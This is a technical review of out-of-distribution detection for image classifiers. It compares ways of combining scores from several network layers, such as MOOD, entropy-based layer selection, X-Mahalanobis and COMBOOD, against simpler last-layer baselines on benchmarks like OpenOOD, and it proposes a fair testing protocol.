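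Guglielmo and Masana tested detectors that use every layer of an 18-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10. At each layer, they computed the energy, a score based on the sum of the exponentials of the layer's activations. They then compared each input's list of energies with those of the training pictures in three ways. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Detector | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|
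| Output layer only | 87.6% | 91.2% |
| Best hidden layer, chosen with the outliers | 90.3% | 96.0% |
| All layers, distance to nearest neighbours | 85.1% | 89.0% |
| All layers, reconstruction error of a small autoencoder | 81.8% | 86.2% |
| All layers, Mahalanobis distance | 66.5% | 87.6% |

On average, all three combinations did worse than the output layer alone, perhaps partly because of how they combine the energies. The nearest-neighbour version, for example, adds up differences in raw energy, so the layers whose energies vary most dominate its score. The Mahalanobis version did beat the output layer on house numbers (94.3% against 91.8%) and textures (93.3% against 89.5%), but it did much worse on photographs of places (63.7% against 89.3%).

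The figures for the best hidden layer are also upper limits because Guglielmo and Masana reported whichever direction worked, and at some of the best layers outliers had *lower* energies than ordinary pictures. A developer without example outliers would have to guess the direction as well as the layer. If a sum treated high energy as unusual at every layer, those layers would make outliers look more ordinary.

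*Prototype Fusion* takes a simpler approach and computes one score for each of the last three stages of the network. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, combining the three stages worked better than using the last one alone. Equal weights also worked better than weights that favoured the earliest, middle or deepest of the three. The comparison didn't include earlier stages, so it supports equal weights only among a few late stages.

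### One layer for each input: MOOD

The best layer depends on the kind of outlier, so a detector could choose a different layer for each input. In *MOOD*, Lin, Dutta Roy and Li (2021) choose the layer based on how simple the image is. They expect simple outliers, such as handwritten digits, to stand out in early layers and complex ones to need deeper layers.

1. Train a network with five classifiers, called *exits*, attached at increasing depths.
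2. Compress the new picture without loss, for instance as a PNG file. Divide the file size by the largest file size among the in-distribution pictures, which gives a complexity $c(x)$.
3. Choose the exit from the complexity. With $k$ exits, the choice is

$$I(x) = \min\left(\lceil k\,c(x) \rceil,\ k\right)$$

4. Run the network only as far as that exit and compute the energy there. Subtract the exit's average energy on ordinary pictures, and compare the result with one threshold that serves all the exits.

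With five exits, a picture with a complexity of 0.35 leaves at the second exit, because $5 \times 0.35 = 1.75$ rounds up to 2.

The subtraction in step 4 corrects for the average, as a z-score does, but not for the spread. On a network for CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC from 84.3% to 85.1%. Lin and colleagues estimate the average from in-distribution test images, though calibration data would work too.

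File size reflects a picture's appearance but is a poor guide to its content. A blurred picture usually compresses well, so the rule would tend to send input A to an early exit, where it stands out. Input B, the sharp picture of an unseen class, would exit at a depth that depends on how much detail it has, even though new content usually shows up late in the network.

Lin and colleagues compared their rule with fixed exits on the CIFAR-100 network, using ten outlier datasets. Computation is given in hundreds of millions of arithmetic operations per image.

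| Exit | Computation | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first | 0.27 | 77.7% | 70.8% |
| Always the second | 0.52 | 83.1% | 57.2% |
| Always the third | 0.69 | 84.7% | 57.8% |
| Always the fourth | 0.88 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Always the fifth | 1.05 | 84.5% | 59.2% |
| Chosen by file size | 0.79 | 85.1% | 57.1% |
| Chosen at random | 0.69 | 83.0% | 60.8% |
| First exit that flags the picture | 0.69 | 84.0% | 66.4% |

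Choosing the exit by file size beat the last exit by only 0.6 points of AUROC, and always using the fourth exit did slightly better than that. A developer wouldn't know in advance that the fourth exit was best, so the rule has some value for detection. Its clearer benefit is speed, since Lin and colleagues report that it reduced computation by 22% on average across the ten sets and by 71% on the simplest one. In their summary, they stress this reduction and describe the detection performance as competitive.

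The rule in the last row flags a picture if any of the five layers does, so each ordinary picture has five chances to raise a false alarm. Lin and colleagues instead attribute the poor result to thresholds set without outliers, and both explanations could be true.

*Prototype Fusion* describes two later methods for choosing layers. ESOOD, a successor to the layer-adaptive detector of Wang and colleagues, picks a layer for each input and stops the network early. In the *Prototype Fusion* tests on CIFAR-10, its average AUROC was 92.7% on an 18-layer ResNet but 81.7% on a DenseNet. EOOD chooses one block for all inputs. It estimates how much information passes between neighbouring blocks and picks the block where ordinary pictures differ most from pictures cut up and shuffled. Shuffled pictures are another stand-in for real outliers, so the chosen block may suit outliers with scrambled shapes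 better than, say, a new kind of animal.

### Averaging three to six layers

The most detailed study of layer choice, by Meza De la Jara and colleagues, tested seven kinds of image model: three trained on captioned images (CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder), three trained on unlabelled images (DINOv2, MAE and MoCo v3), and vision transformers trained on labelled images. The ordinary data came from ImageNet, and the outliers were plants and animals from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and textures.

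For the caption-trained models, they used *maximum concept matching* (MCM). This score compares the image's representation with those of short texts such as "a photo of a cat", one per class, and converts the similarities to probabilities. A low top probability suggests an outlier. To score an earlier layer, they passed its activations through the model's final projection, which had not been trained on that layer. For models with an ordinary classifier, they passed the earlier layer's activations through the classifier and took the top probability.

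Replacing the last layer with another single layer rarely helped, and which layers did help depended on the model. An early layer of DINOv2, for example, had a lower FPR95 than the last layer. Averaging across layers worked better. Meza De la Jara and colleagues tried every subset of a given size that included the last layer, and found the largest gains with three to six well-chosen layers. Larger combinations tended to add repeated or noisy information.

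The gains varied by model:

- Smaller CLIP models improved steadily as layers were added.
- MAE and MoCo v3 improved moderately, and SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 less reliably.
- Supervised transformers hardly changed.
- The larger CLIP ViT-L/14 and Perception Encoder got worse with long combinations.

Their explanation is that averaging works when layers differ in what they represent but mostly agree on the class. Smaller CLIP models have both properties. In supervised transformers, the early layers spread their probabilities almost evenly over the classes, so including them in the average adds little. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing a handful of models that also differ in size, training data and method.

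Meza De la Jara and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that is partly wrong. They claim that the average gap between ordinary and outlier scores is larger after fusion than at the best single layer. But averaging the layers' scores also averages their gaps, so layers with gaps of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give a fused gap of 0.2. Averaging can improve detection only by reducing the variation around the gap.

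### Choosing the subset by entropy

A developer needs a way to choose the subset of layers without examples of outliers. Meza De la Jara and colleagues consider only combinations of at most five layers that include the last layer, which gives 562 combinations for a 12-layer model. For each combination they do the following.

1. Average the layer scores for a set of unlabelled ordinary pictures.
2. Sort the averages into a histogram, and let $p_b$ be the share that falls in bin $b$.
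3. Compute the entropy of the histogram:

$$H = -\sum_b p_b \ln p_b$$

They keep the combination with the lowest entropy. Low entropy means the scores are concentrated in a few bins, which they take as a sign that the detector is confident about ordinary images and will separate them well from outliers.

A score that gives every picture the same value shows the weakness of this reasoning. All pictures fall in one bin, so the entropy is zero, the lowest possible, but the score detects nothing. Detection depends on the distance between ordinary and outlier scores relative to their spread, and the histogram shows only the spread of the ordinary scores.

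The rule can also fail in less extreme cases. Suppose the scores at layer 1 have a standard deviation of 0.01 and outliers score the same as ordinary pictures. At layer 2 the standard deviation is 0.05, and outliers score 0.30 lower, a gap of six standard deviations. With bins 0.01 wide and bell-shaped scores, the entropy is about 1.4 for layer 1 and 3.0 for layer 2, so the rule ranks layer 1 higher even though it is useless for detecting outliers.

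Including the last layer in every combination rules out a fully constant score, but an early layer that gives almost the same score to every picture can still mislead the rule. Averaging that layer with the last one halves the spread of the scores and leaves their ranking unchanged. If the bins cover a fixed range, the entropy drops by about 0.7, so the rule prefers the pair even though it detects exactly as well as the last layer alone. If each histogram instead runs from the lowest to the highest score of its own combination, the entropy stays the same, but one extreme score can squeeze all the others into a few bins and make a combination look good.

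The evidence for the rule is empirical. On two CLIP models, combinations with lower entropy tended to have a lower average FPR95, and the relationship was stronger for short combinations. Entropy also performed better than the alternatives, which included the standard deviation, the kurtosis (a measure of heavy tails) and an average over all layers. Meza De la Jara and colleagues made these comparisons with benchmark outliers, so the choice of entropy depended on outliers, although the rule itself doesn't use any.

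They also tried choosing layers at random, which did about as well on average but varied much more between draws. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from averaging a few layers, and the entropy rule mainly protects against an unlucky choice.

### How well the chosen subsets worked

The table compares the FPR95 of MCM at the last layer with that of MCM averaged over the chosen layers, for two CLIP models that cut images into patches of different sizes.

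| Outliers | ViT-B/16, last layer | ViT-B/16, chosen layers | ViT-B/32, last layer | ViT-B/32, chosen layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.7% | 16.0% | 33.9% | 12.0% |
| SUN | 37.4% | 45.6% | 41.0% | 29.0% |
| Places | 43.7% | 35.7% | 46.7% | 35.7% |
| Textures | 57.3% | 25.5% | 60.9% | 39.4% |
| Average | 42.3% | 30.7% | 45.6% | 29.0% |

The averages fell by 12 and 17 points, a large gain for a change that requires no training. But on ViT-B/16, the detector missed more SUN scenes than before. This is odd because SUN and Places are both collections of scenes, and results on Places improved. In every other ImageNet result that Meza De la Jara and colleagues report for this score, Places is harder than SUN, so the two figures may have been swapped. If so, the detector missed slightly fewer SUN scenes, and its miss rate on Places rose from 43.7% to 45.6%. Either way, averaging layers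 made one of the scene collections harder to detect.

The gain from averaging layers was also smaller on other models and with better scoring methods. It was 3.6 points on a CLIP ResNet and 0.1 points on ViT-L/14. On ViT-B/16, NegLabel and CSP already had a much lower FPR95 before averaging (25.4% and 17.5%), and averaging lowered it by 1.6 points for NegLabel and 2.0 points for CSP. Both methods also compare pictures with texts describing things outside the known classes.

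Results were mixed when Pascal VOC, a smaller collection of everyday objects, served as the ordinary data. On ViT-B/16 the average FPR95 fell from 40.2% to 27.0%. On ViT-B/32 it fell only from 44.8% to 43.8%, and for Places it rose from 37.7% to 49.2%. Meza De la Jara and colleagues write that their method had the best average on both ordinary datasets, but in their own comparison on Pascal VOC, SeTAR combined with a local version of MCM did slightly better on both FPR95 (26.7%) and AUROC (94.6% against 93.5%).

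Detection of near outliers, which many multi-layer detectors handle badly, improved here. On two difficult sets for ImageNet, the average AUROC rose from 68.1% to 75.7%. FPR95 fell from 85.1% to 74.8%, which still leaves about three quarters of the near outliers undetected.

The best layer combinations differed between the two ordinary datasets, and only four appeared in both the top 50 for ImageNet and the top 50 for Pascal VOC. Meza De la Jara and colleagues conclude that no fixed set of layers is good enough for general use. Their figures support a milder conclusion, because the four shared combinations had an average FPR95 of 30.0%, compared with 28.8% when the entropy rule chose separately for each dataset. However, they needed the outliers to find the shared combinations.

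### Mixing the features and measuring one distance

A detector can also combine the activations themselves before it computes any score. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Mahalanobis*, do this for pretrained transformers. They calculate an importance weight for each layer, add up the weighted activations, and measure one Mahalanobis distance on the result. With weights $w_\ell$, the mixed features are

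$$g(x) = \sum_\ell w_\ell\, f_\ell(x)$$

The distance then uses the class means and covariance matrix of $g$ instead of those of a single layer. The threshold and false alarm rate work as they do for a single-layer detector, and the developer has no layer scores to normalise or merge.

Wei and colleagues report better detection than existing methods, both with the pretrained model unchanged and with a small part of it adjusted on in-distribution data. Their tests included long-tailed datasets, in which a few classes have most of the examples.

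Adding activations only makes sense if the layers have the same number of channels and each channel represents roughly the same feature in every layer. Transformers come close to this, because each block adds its output to the activations it received. Convolutional networks don't, since the number of channels usually changes between stages and channel 5 in one stage has no particular relation to channel 5 in the next.

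Mixing features before scoring keeps the direction of each deviation, which a distance discards. The table compares two methods on four layers with one channel each, assuming that the ordinary values are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. It gives detection rates at 5% false alarms for an equal mixture scored with one squared distance and for the sum of four separate squared distances.

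| Outlier's shift at the four layers | Mixed features, one distance | Sum of four distances |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | 52% | 32% |
| 0, 0, 0, +2 | 17% | 32% |
| +1, +1, −1, −1 | 5% | 32% |

The mixture does better when all the layers shift the same way, because the shifts add up while the random variation partly cancels. When the shifts oppose each other, they cancel too, so the mixture can't detect the outlier and no later step can recover it. In a real transformer, neighbouring layers share much of their variation, so averaging would remove less noise than in this example and the advantage in the first row would be smaller.

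Mixing weights tuned on example outliers would have the same bias as fitted weights on scores. They also have to account for scale, because a layer with long activation vectors dominates the sum. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that vector length varies strongly even within one class and correlates with the Mahalanobis distance. Rescaling every vector to length 1 before estimating the means and covariance consistently improved detection on ImageNet and CIFAR models. These results suggest that rescaling each layer's activations before mixing them should also stop any one layer from dominating.

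Joining the layers end to end into one long list avoids the cancellation. Any mixture is a weighted sum of entries in the joined list, so a Mahalanobis distance on that list can respond to every pattern that a mixture can, and to the opposing shifts as well. The drawback is a much larger covariance matrix. For a transformer with 12 layers of 768 channels, the joined matrix has about 42 million separate entries, compared with about 295,000 for a mixture, and it can't be inverted with fewer than 9,216 training pictures.

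In *Combining Outlierness Scores and Feature Extraction Techniques*, Walkowiak, Szyc and Maciejewski (2023) took networks for CIFAR-10, averaged each channel over its positions after every block, and joined the results. They then computed either a Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor. The table gives AUROCs for the last layer and for the joined layers.

| Network | Outliers | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, joined | Local outlier factor, last layer | Local outlier factor, joined |
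|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | House numbers | 92.6% | 94.6% | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 82.0% | 80.5% | 82.5% | 83.4% |
| WideResNet | House numbers | 97.8% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-100 | 90.3% | 84.8% | 89.0% | 89.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | House numbers | 85.4% | 86.2% | 76.1% | 92.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100 | 86.9% | 87.0% | 85.0% | 86.8% |

Joining the layers improved the local outlier factor in all six cases, by 0.4 to 16.6 points. It improved the Mahalanobis distance in three cases and made it worse in the other three, most of all on CIFAR-100 images, which are near outliers. Walkowiak and colleagues fit a separate covariance matrix for each class, with only 5,000 training images per matrix, and joining the layers adds channels, so each matrix has more entries to estimate. That could explain why the Mahalanobis distance sometimes got worse while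 the local outlier factor, which needs no covariance matrix, did not.

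## Testing a combined detector against simpler ones

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own detectors on outliers and networks they chose. A fair test checks whether a combined detector beats simpler ones on outliers that weren't used to build it. Developers can follow the steps below to run such a test, or use them to judge a published paper as a reader.

### A protocol, and the fault each step exposes

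1. Decide what the detector should flag. A blurred cat is an outlier to a developer who wants to catch faulty cameras, but an ordinary input to one whose classifier still recognises the cat. Without this decision, a flag on the same picture can count as a success in one table and a false alarm in another.

2. Use separate ordinary pictures to train the network, set the scales, fit the weights, set the threshold and run the test. Example outliers used for fitting must stay out of the test too. This exposes scores that look good only because the detector has seen the data before.

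3. Hold out whole types of shift, and not only some of the pictures. Fit the weights on blur and noise, test them on unseen classes, then swap. This exposes weights that suit only their own examples.

4. Inspect the outliers. Pictures of known classes that slip into an outlier set make a good detector look bad, and traces of resizing make a bad one look good.

5. Rerun three simple detectors on the same network. The last layer alone shows whether the other layers add anything. The best single layer, chosen without outliers, shows whether the gain came only from finding one good layer. One way to choose it is to adapt the removed-class tuning of Mondal and colleagues. The plain mean of z-scores shows whether the fitted weights do more than put the layers on one scale.

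6. Report every outlier set, the worst result, and the spread over several networks trained from different random starts. An average can hide a type of outlier that the detector never catches, and a lucky training run can look like a better method.

7. Measure the false alarm rate on fresh ordinary pictures. This exposes a threshold that assumes independent layers or comes from training data. With 1,000 calibration pictures and 1,000 test pictures, a correctly set 5% threshold typically gives a measured rate within about 1 percentage point of 5%. A measured 12% is therefore a real fault, while 6% may be chance.

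8. Repeat that measurement on shifted pictures of known classes, and record the time and memory the detector needs. This exposes detectors that reject work the classifier can do, or that cost more than the classifier itself.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, found faults of this kind in earlier work, including the previous version of their own benchmark. In that version, some outlier classes available for training also appeared in the test, which they say turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. They removed 1,203 TinyImageNet pictures and 1,305 pictures of places because their content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They also dropped the shrunken versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet because their obvious artefacts make detection trivial, so the earlier suspicion about Lee and colleagues' benchmark was well founded.

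Their results for Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier itself on example outliers, also support the third step. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data, it had the best AUROC on near outliers, 88.3%, and one of the near test sets resembled its training outliers. On far outliers its AUROC was 81.4%, and several detectors that used no example outliers did better.

### Older multi-layer detectors on a shared benchmark

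Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the benchmark in *OpenOOD*. They complained that some papers reported results only on datasets where their method did well, and that papers prepared the same pictures differently. The benchmark's near outliers differ from ordinary data only in content, while its far outliers also look plainly different.

Zhang and colleagues extended the benchmark to nearly 40 methods. They trained three ResNet-18 networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and used one existing ResNet-50 for the full ImageNet. The original and extended versions of the benchmark define "positive" in opposite ways, so their FPR95 figures can't be compared directly.

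Zhang and colleagues tuned the detectors on some held-out ordinary test pictures and outliers, and kept the settings with the best AUROC. The tuning outliers share no classes with the test outliers, but they come from the same source as one test set. For the CIFAR networks, the tuning outliers are 1,000 TinyImageNet pictures from 20 classes, and other TinyImageNet pictures serve as near outliers in the test. The table gives AUROCs for the two best-known multi-layer detectors and two simpler ones.

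| Ordinary data | Outliers | Top probability | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, several layers | Gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 84.2% | 60.4% | 58.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 89.7% | 73.9% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 58.7% | 46.3% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 69.4% | 66.0% | 73.4% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near | 83.3% | 61.9% | 54.3% | 67.7% |
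| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far | 90.1% | 74.7% | 69.3% | 71.2% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Near | 76.0% | 55.4% | 49.7% | 61.7% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Far | 85.2% | 74.3% | 67.5% | 79.7% |

Using several layers made the Mahalanobis detector worse in all eight rows, by 3 to 24 points. The multi-layer version did no better than guessing on near outliers for the full ImageNet. The Gram detector beat the last-layer Mahalanobis distance in half the rows. The classifier's top probability beat both multi-layer detectors in every row.

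These results are very poor for methods that reported detection rates above 90%, and the choice of tuning outliers doesn't easily explain them. Zhang and colleagues describe how they tuned detectors in general, but not how they set the ensemble's layer weights. If they fitted the weights on TinyImageNet pictures, the ensemble should have roughly matched the last layer on near outliers for CIFAR-100, because a regression that includes the last layer can give the other layers almost no weight. Instead, the ensemble trailed by 12 points. If they added the layers' scores without fitted weights, differences in scale could have hurt the ensemble's performance.

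In February 2024, an OpenOOD user opened an issue asking for a second look at how the code sets the ensemble's number of layers. The request doesn't establish an error, but it is a good reason to rerun the ensemble before relying on its exact figures.

Variation across the three training runs limits finer comparisons. On near outliers for CIFAR-10, the Gram detector's AUROC had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so its 1.8-point deficit against the Mahalanobis ensemble could be noise. Both scored more than 27 points below the top probability, a gap too large for training noise to explain.

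Zhang and colleagues found that no method performed best in every test. Among methods that need no retraining, ASH had the highest AUROC on far outliers for ImageNet, at 95.7%, but it reached 78.5% on far outliers for CIFAR-10. It also did much worse when they replaced the ResNet-50 with a transformer, so a ranking from one dataset and one network design may not hold for others. Mondal and colleagues found that rankings also changed with the tuning set.

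### A stronger last layer

The last-layer Mahalanobis distance is a weak baseline in that table, so a combination that beats it may still do worse than a stronger last-layer score. *Mahalanobis++* provides such a score by normalising every activation vector to length 1, which adds no settings to tune.

Without normalisation, inputs with short activation vectors got small distances on a SwinV2 transformer whether or not they were outliers, so the detector missed many outliers. Very simple pictures are an extreme case, since a plain black image can produce little activation and so end up close to the ordinary data.

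The paper tested 44 publicly available ImageNet models on the five outlier sets from OpenOOD. Normalising the vectors lowered the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance from 42.5% to 34.9%. ViM, which combines the network's output with a feature score and was the best earlier method not based on a Mahalanobis distance, had an average FPR95 of 41.9%. Normalisation helped on 41 of the models. Two of the exceptions were vision transformers whose vector lengths already behaved much as a Gaussian model predicts, and the third was a ResNet-50, whose FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%.

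The same detector can perform very differently on two networks of the same design. On a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, the unnormalised distance missed 95.5% of outliers, compared with 49.5% on the ordinary ResNet-50. Normalising the vectors cut the contrastive network's miss rate to 44.5%.

The researchers also ran 17 checks with synthetic noise pictures, and counted a check as failed if the detector missed at least 10% of the pictures in it. The unnormalised distance failed 5, 10 and 14 checks on three models, while the normalised version failed none. The noise pictures don't resemble photographs, so a test using only natural outliers would have missed the fault.

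Normalisation also spread the false alarms more evenly across classes. On the SwinV2 model, the ordinary pictures that the detector wrongly flagged came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 after it. The change partly corrects the class differences that a shared scale can hide.

The advantage was smaller on small networks. On CIFAR-100, normalisation reduced the share of missed outliers from 79.5% to 72.9% on a ResNet-18 and from 76.6% to 74.5% on a ResNet-34. A nearest-neighbour score at the last layer missed 76.6% and 74.4%, respectively. All of these detectors are poor, so other layers had more room to help than on a strong ImageNet model. Much of the literature on combining layers uses networks of about this size.

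None of the detectors in that comparison uses early layers. Anyone claiming that a combined detector has an advantage at ImageNet scale should therefore include the normalised distance among the baselines, and preferably also use it as the combined detector's last-layer score.

### Depth, or just a second score?

When a combined detector outperforms one that uses only the last layer, the improvement may come from using earlier layers or from combining two scores whose errors differ. Separating these causes requires comparing four detectors.

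| | One kind of score | Several kinds of score |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | Normalised Mahalanobis distance, or nearest neighbours | Multi-Method Ensemble |
| Several layers | Mean of z-scores, Mahalanobis ensemble, Gram | COMBOOD |

*COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) adds two scores. The first is based on the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example at the last layer, after normalising vector length. The second uses the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer, so a network with 17 activation layers produces 34 numbers per picture. The detector transforms these numbers to make their distributions more symmetric, standardises them, and computes one Mahalanobis distance from the whole list. This second score comes from a joint model across layers, like those described earlier, but with two simple statistics per layer instead of an anomaly score.

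With $d_k$ for the neighbour distance, $D$ for the Mahalanobis distance and $n$ for the number of features, the combined confidence is, apart from a constant,

$$\text{confidence}(x) = -\sqrt{n}\,\ln d_k(x) - \tfrac{1}{2} D(x)^2$$

A low value means an outlier. Rajasekaran and colleagues avoid weights because the user would have to pick them ad hoc, but $\sqrt{n}$ is a weight. If $n$ is the width of the last layer, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 23 for a ResNet-18 with 512 channels and 45 for a ResNet-50 with 2,048. The balance between the two parts then depends on the network's width, which has no obvious connection to how reliable each part is.

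The table gives AUROCs for each part alone and for the combination.

| Ordinary data | Outliers | Nearest neighbours, last layer | Extreme values, all layers | COMBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 90.6% | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 93.0% | 90.5% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.2% | 70.8% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 82.4% | 79.5% | 85.9% |
| ImageNet | Near | 80.8% | 62.8% | 81.4% |
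| ImageNet | Far | 98.0% | 88.2% | 98.4% |

The combination beat both of its parts in five of six rows, although at ImageNet scale it scored only about half a point higher than the last layer alone. The 3.5-point gain on far outliers for CIFAR-100 was uneven across sets, which shows why step 6 calls for results on each one. COMBOOD was much better on house numbers (97.7% against 84.2%) and textures (90.2% against 83.7%), but worse on handwritten digits and places. It also scored lower than nearest neighbours alone on both near-outlier sets.

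Each part of COMBOOD uses a different kind of score and a different set of layers, so the results can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the layers. Combining a nearest-neighbour score with a Mahalanobis distance, both at the last layer, would help separate them, but that comparison is missing. Using several layers does seem to help on house numbers, where the extreme values alone reached 98.8%.

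The test has other problems. Rajasekaran and colleagues add a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix and compared different values of it on the test sets, which breaks step 2. They write that COMBOOD beats ODIN in all experiments, but on near outliers for CIFAR-100 ODIN scored 79.8% and COMBOOD 78.8%. Their figures for older detectors also don't match the benchmark they cite. They list 58.6% for the Mahalanobis detector on near outliers for CIFAR-10, where Zhang and colleagues report 84.2% for the last layer and 60.4% for the ensemble. The nearest-neighbour figures for CIFAR-10 do match, so that comparison is the most reliable.

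Under McNemar's test, which compares two detectors on the same pictures, most of the improvements over nearest neighbours were statistically significant. The test accounts for chance in the choice of test pictures but not in training the network. Measuring the effect of chance in training requires several training runs.

*Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Rakotoarivony) combines several scores using only the final features and the output. The ensemble multiplies scores based on the distance to decision boundaries, how well the features fit their main directions of variation, the similarity to class averages, and others. On ImageNet with the BiT model, it missed 27.6% of outliers, which Rakotoarivony reports as 6 points better than the best existing method. Gains of this size are therefore possible without early layers.

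The theory for it is weaker. Rakotoarivony proves that, under one assumption, the product of the scores has at least as large a gap between the ordinary and outlier averages as the best single score. But a larger gap doesn't guarantee better detection. Suppose one score is always 2 for ordinary inputs and always 1 for outliers, so it separates them perfectly. Now suppose we multiply it by a useless score that is 0.5 or 1.5 at random for every input. The assumption holds and the average gap is still 1, but the AUROC falls from 100% to 75%, because half the outliers now score 1.5 and half the ordinary inputs score 1.

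The assumption is that two scores agree more on ordinary inputs than on outliers. Rakotoarivony checked this by comparing the class predicted from the output with the class whose average features are nearest. On a vision transformer, the two predictions agreed for 90% of ImageNet pictures (the ordinary inputs), 43% of iNaturalist pictures and 66% of pictures of places. Disagreement alone would make a poor detector because it would flag 10% of ordinary pictures, but it is still evidence of an outlier, and a weighted sum of the two scores discards it.

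### False alarms on shifted pictures of known classes

The three-layer example treated the blurred picture as an outlier. If the classifier still recognises blurred pictures and the developer wants the detector to accept them, a different detector does better on the same numbers. The table shows the share of each group that two detectors flag under the earlier assumptions.

| Detector | Blurred, known class | Sharp, unseen class |
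|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 7% | 88% |
| Equal weights on three layers | 81% | 71% |

The last layer is now better on both counts. The early layer that made the combination attractive produces nearly all of its false alarms.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) introduced tests that count shifted pictures of known classes as in-distribution. In one, a detector for handwritten digits must accept photographs of house numbers, because they show the same ten digits. In another, the shifted pictures are corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

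Zhang and colleagues ran the test at ImageNet scale. They added corrupted pictures, pictures in other styles such as paintings, and a newly collected set of ImageNet photographs to the ordinary pictures, and left the outliers unchanged. Most detectors' AUROC on near outliers fell by more than 10 points. The AUROC of the top-probability detector fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near outliers and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far ones. MOS, a method that sorts classes into groups during training, had the smallest drop on near outliers, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

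Last-layer detectors have this problem too. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compared pictures of new classes with pictures of known classes in new styles, at similar distances from ImageNet according to an independent network. Modern detectors reacted more strongly to new styles than to new classes. Zooming in on one photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged but lowered the photograph's ranking by 38.4% under ViM and 39.6% under ReAct. That single picture was chosen as an illustration, so the comparison across the dataset is better evidence.

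Some flags on shifted pictures are useful. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4% when shifted pictures were added to the ordinary ones, and a developer would want a warning about many of its mistakes. A single AUROC can't distinguish these warnings from false alarms, so it is better to report the share flagged separately for shifted pictures the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong.

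### Time and memory

Zhang and colleagues timed the detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-50, from when the batch entered the network until the scores came out. Using the top probability or ReAct added little time to the normal run. Other detectors, including nearest neighbours and ASH, could take orders of magnitude longer.

A nearest-neighbour detector that stores 2,048 numbers for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures needs about 10.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The Mahalanobis distance needs these vectors only during fitting, although Zhang and colleagues group it with the methods that store them. After fitting, it needs only the class means and one covariance matrix, which take about 25 megabytes. Scoring all four stages of a ResNet-50, with each channel averaged over its positions, raises this to about 38 megabytes, so memory is no obstacle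 to using the Mahalanobis distance on several layers.

A detector's running time depends mostly on what it does at each layer. The network's normal run already produces the activations, and computing a few distances from them adds little time. Lee and colleagues' detector is slow because it adds noise to the input, and the Gram detector is slow because it uses large matrices.

Rajasekaran and colleagues report an average of 5.4 milliseconds per image for COMBOOD with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They timed its two parts separately and recorded the slower time because the parts can run at the same time. The parts may compete for a single graphics card, so a developer with only one should time the whole detector on the machine that will run it.
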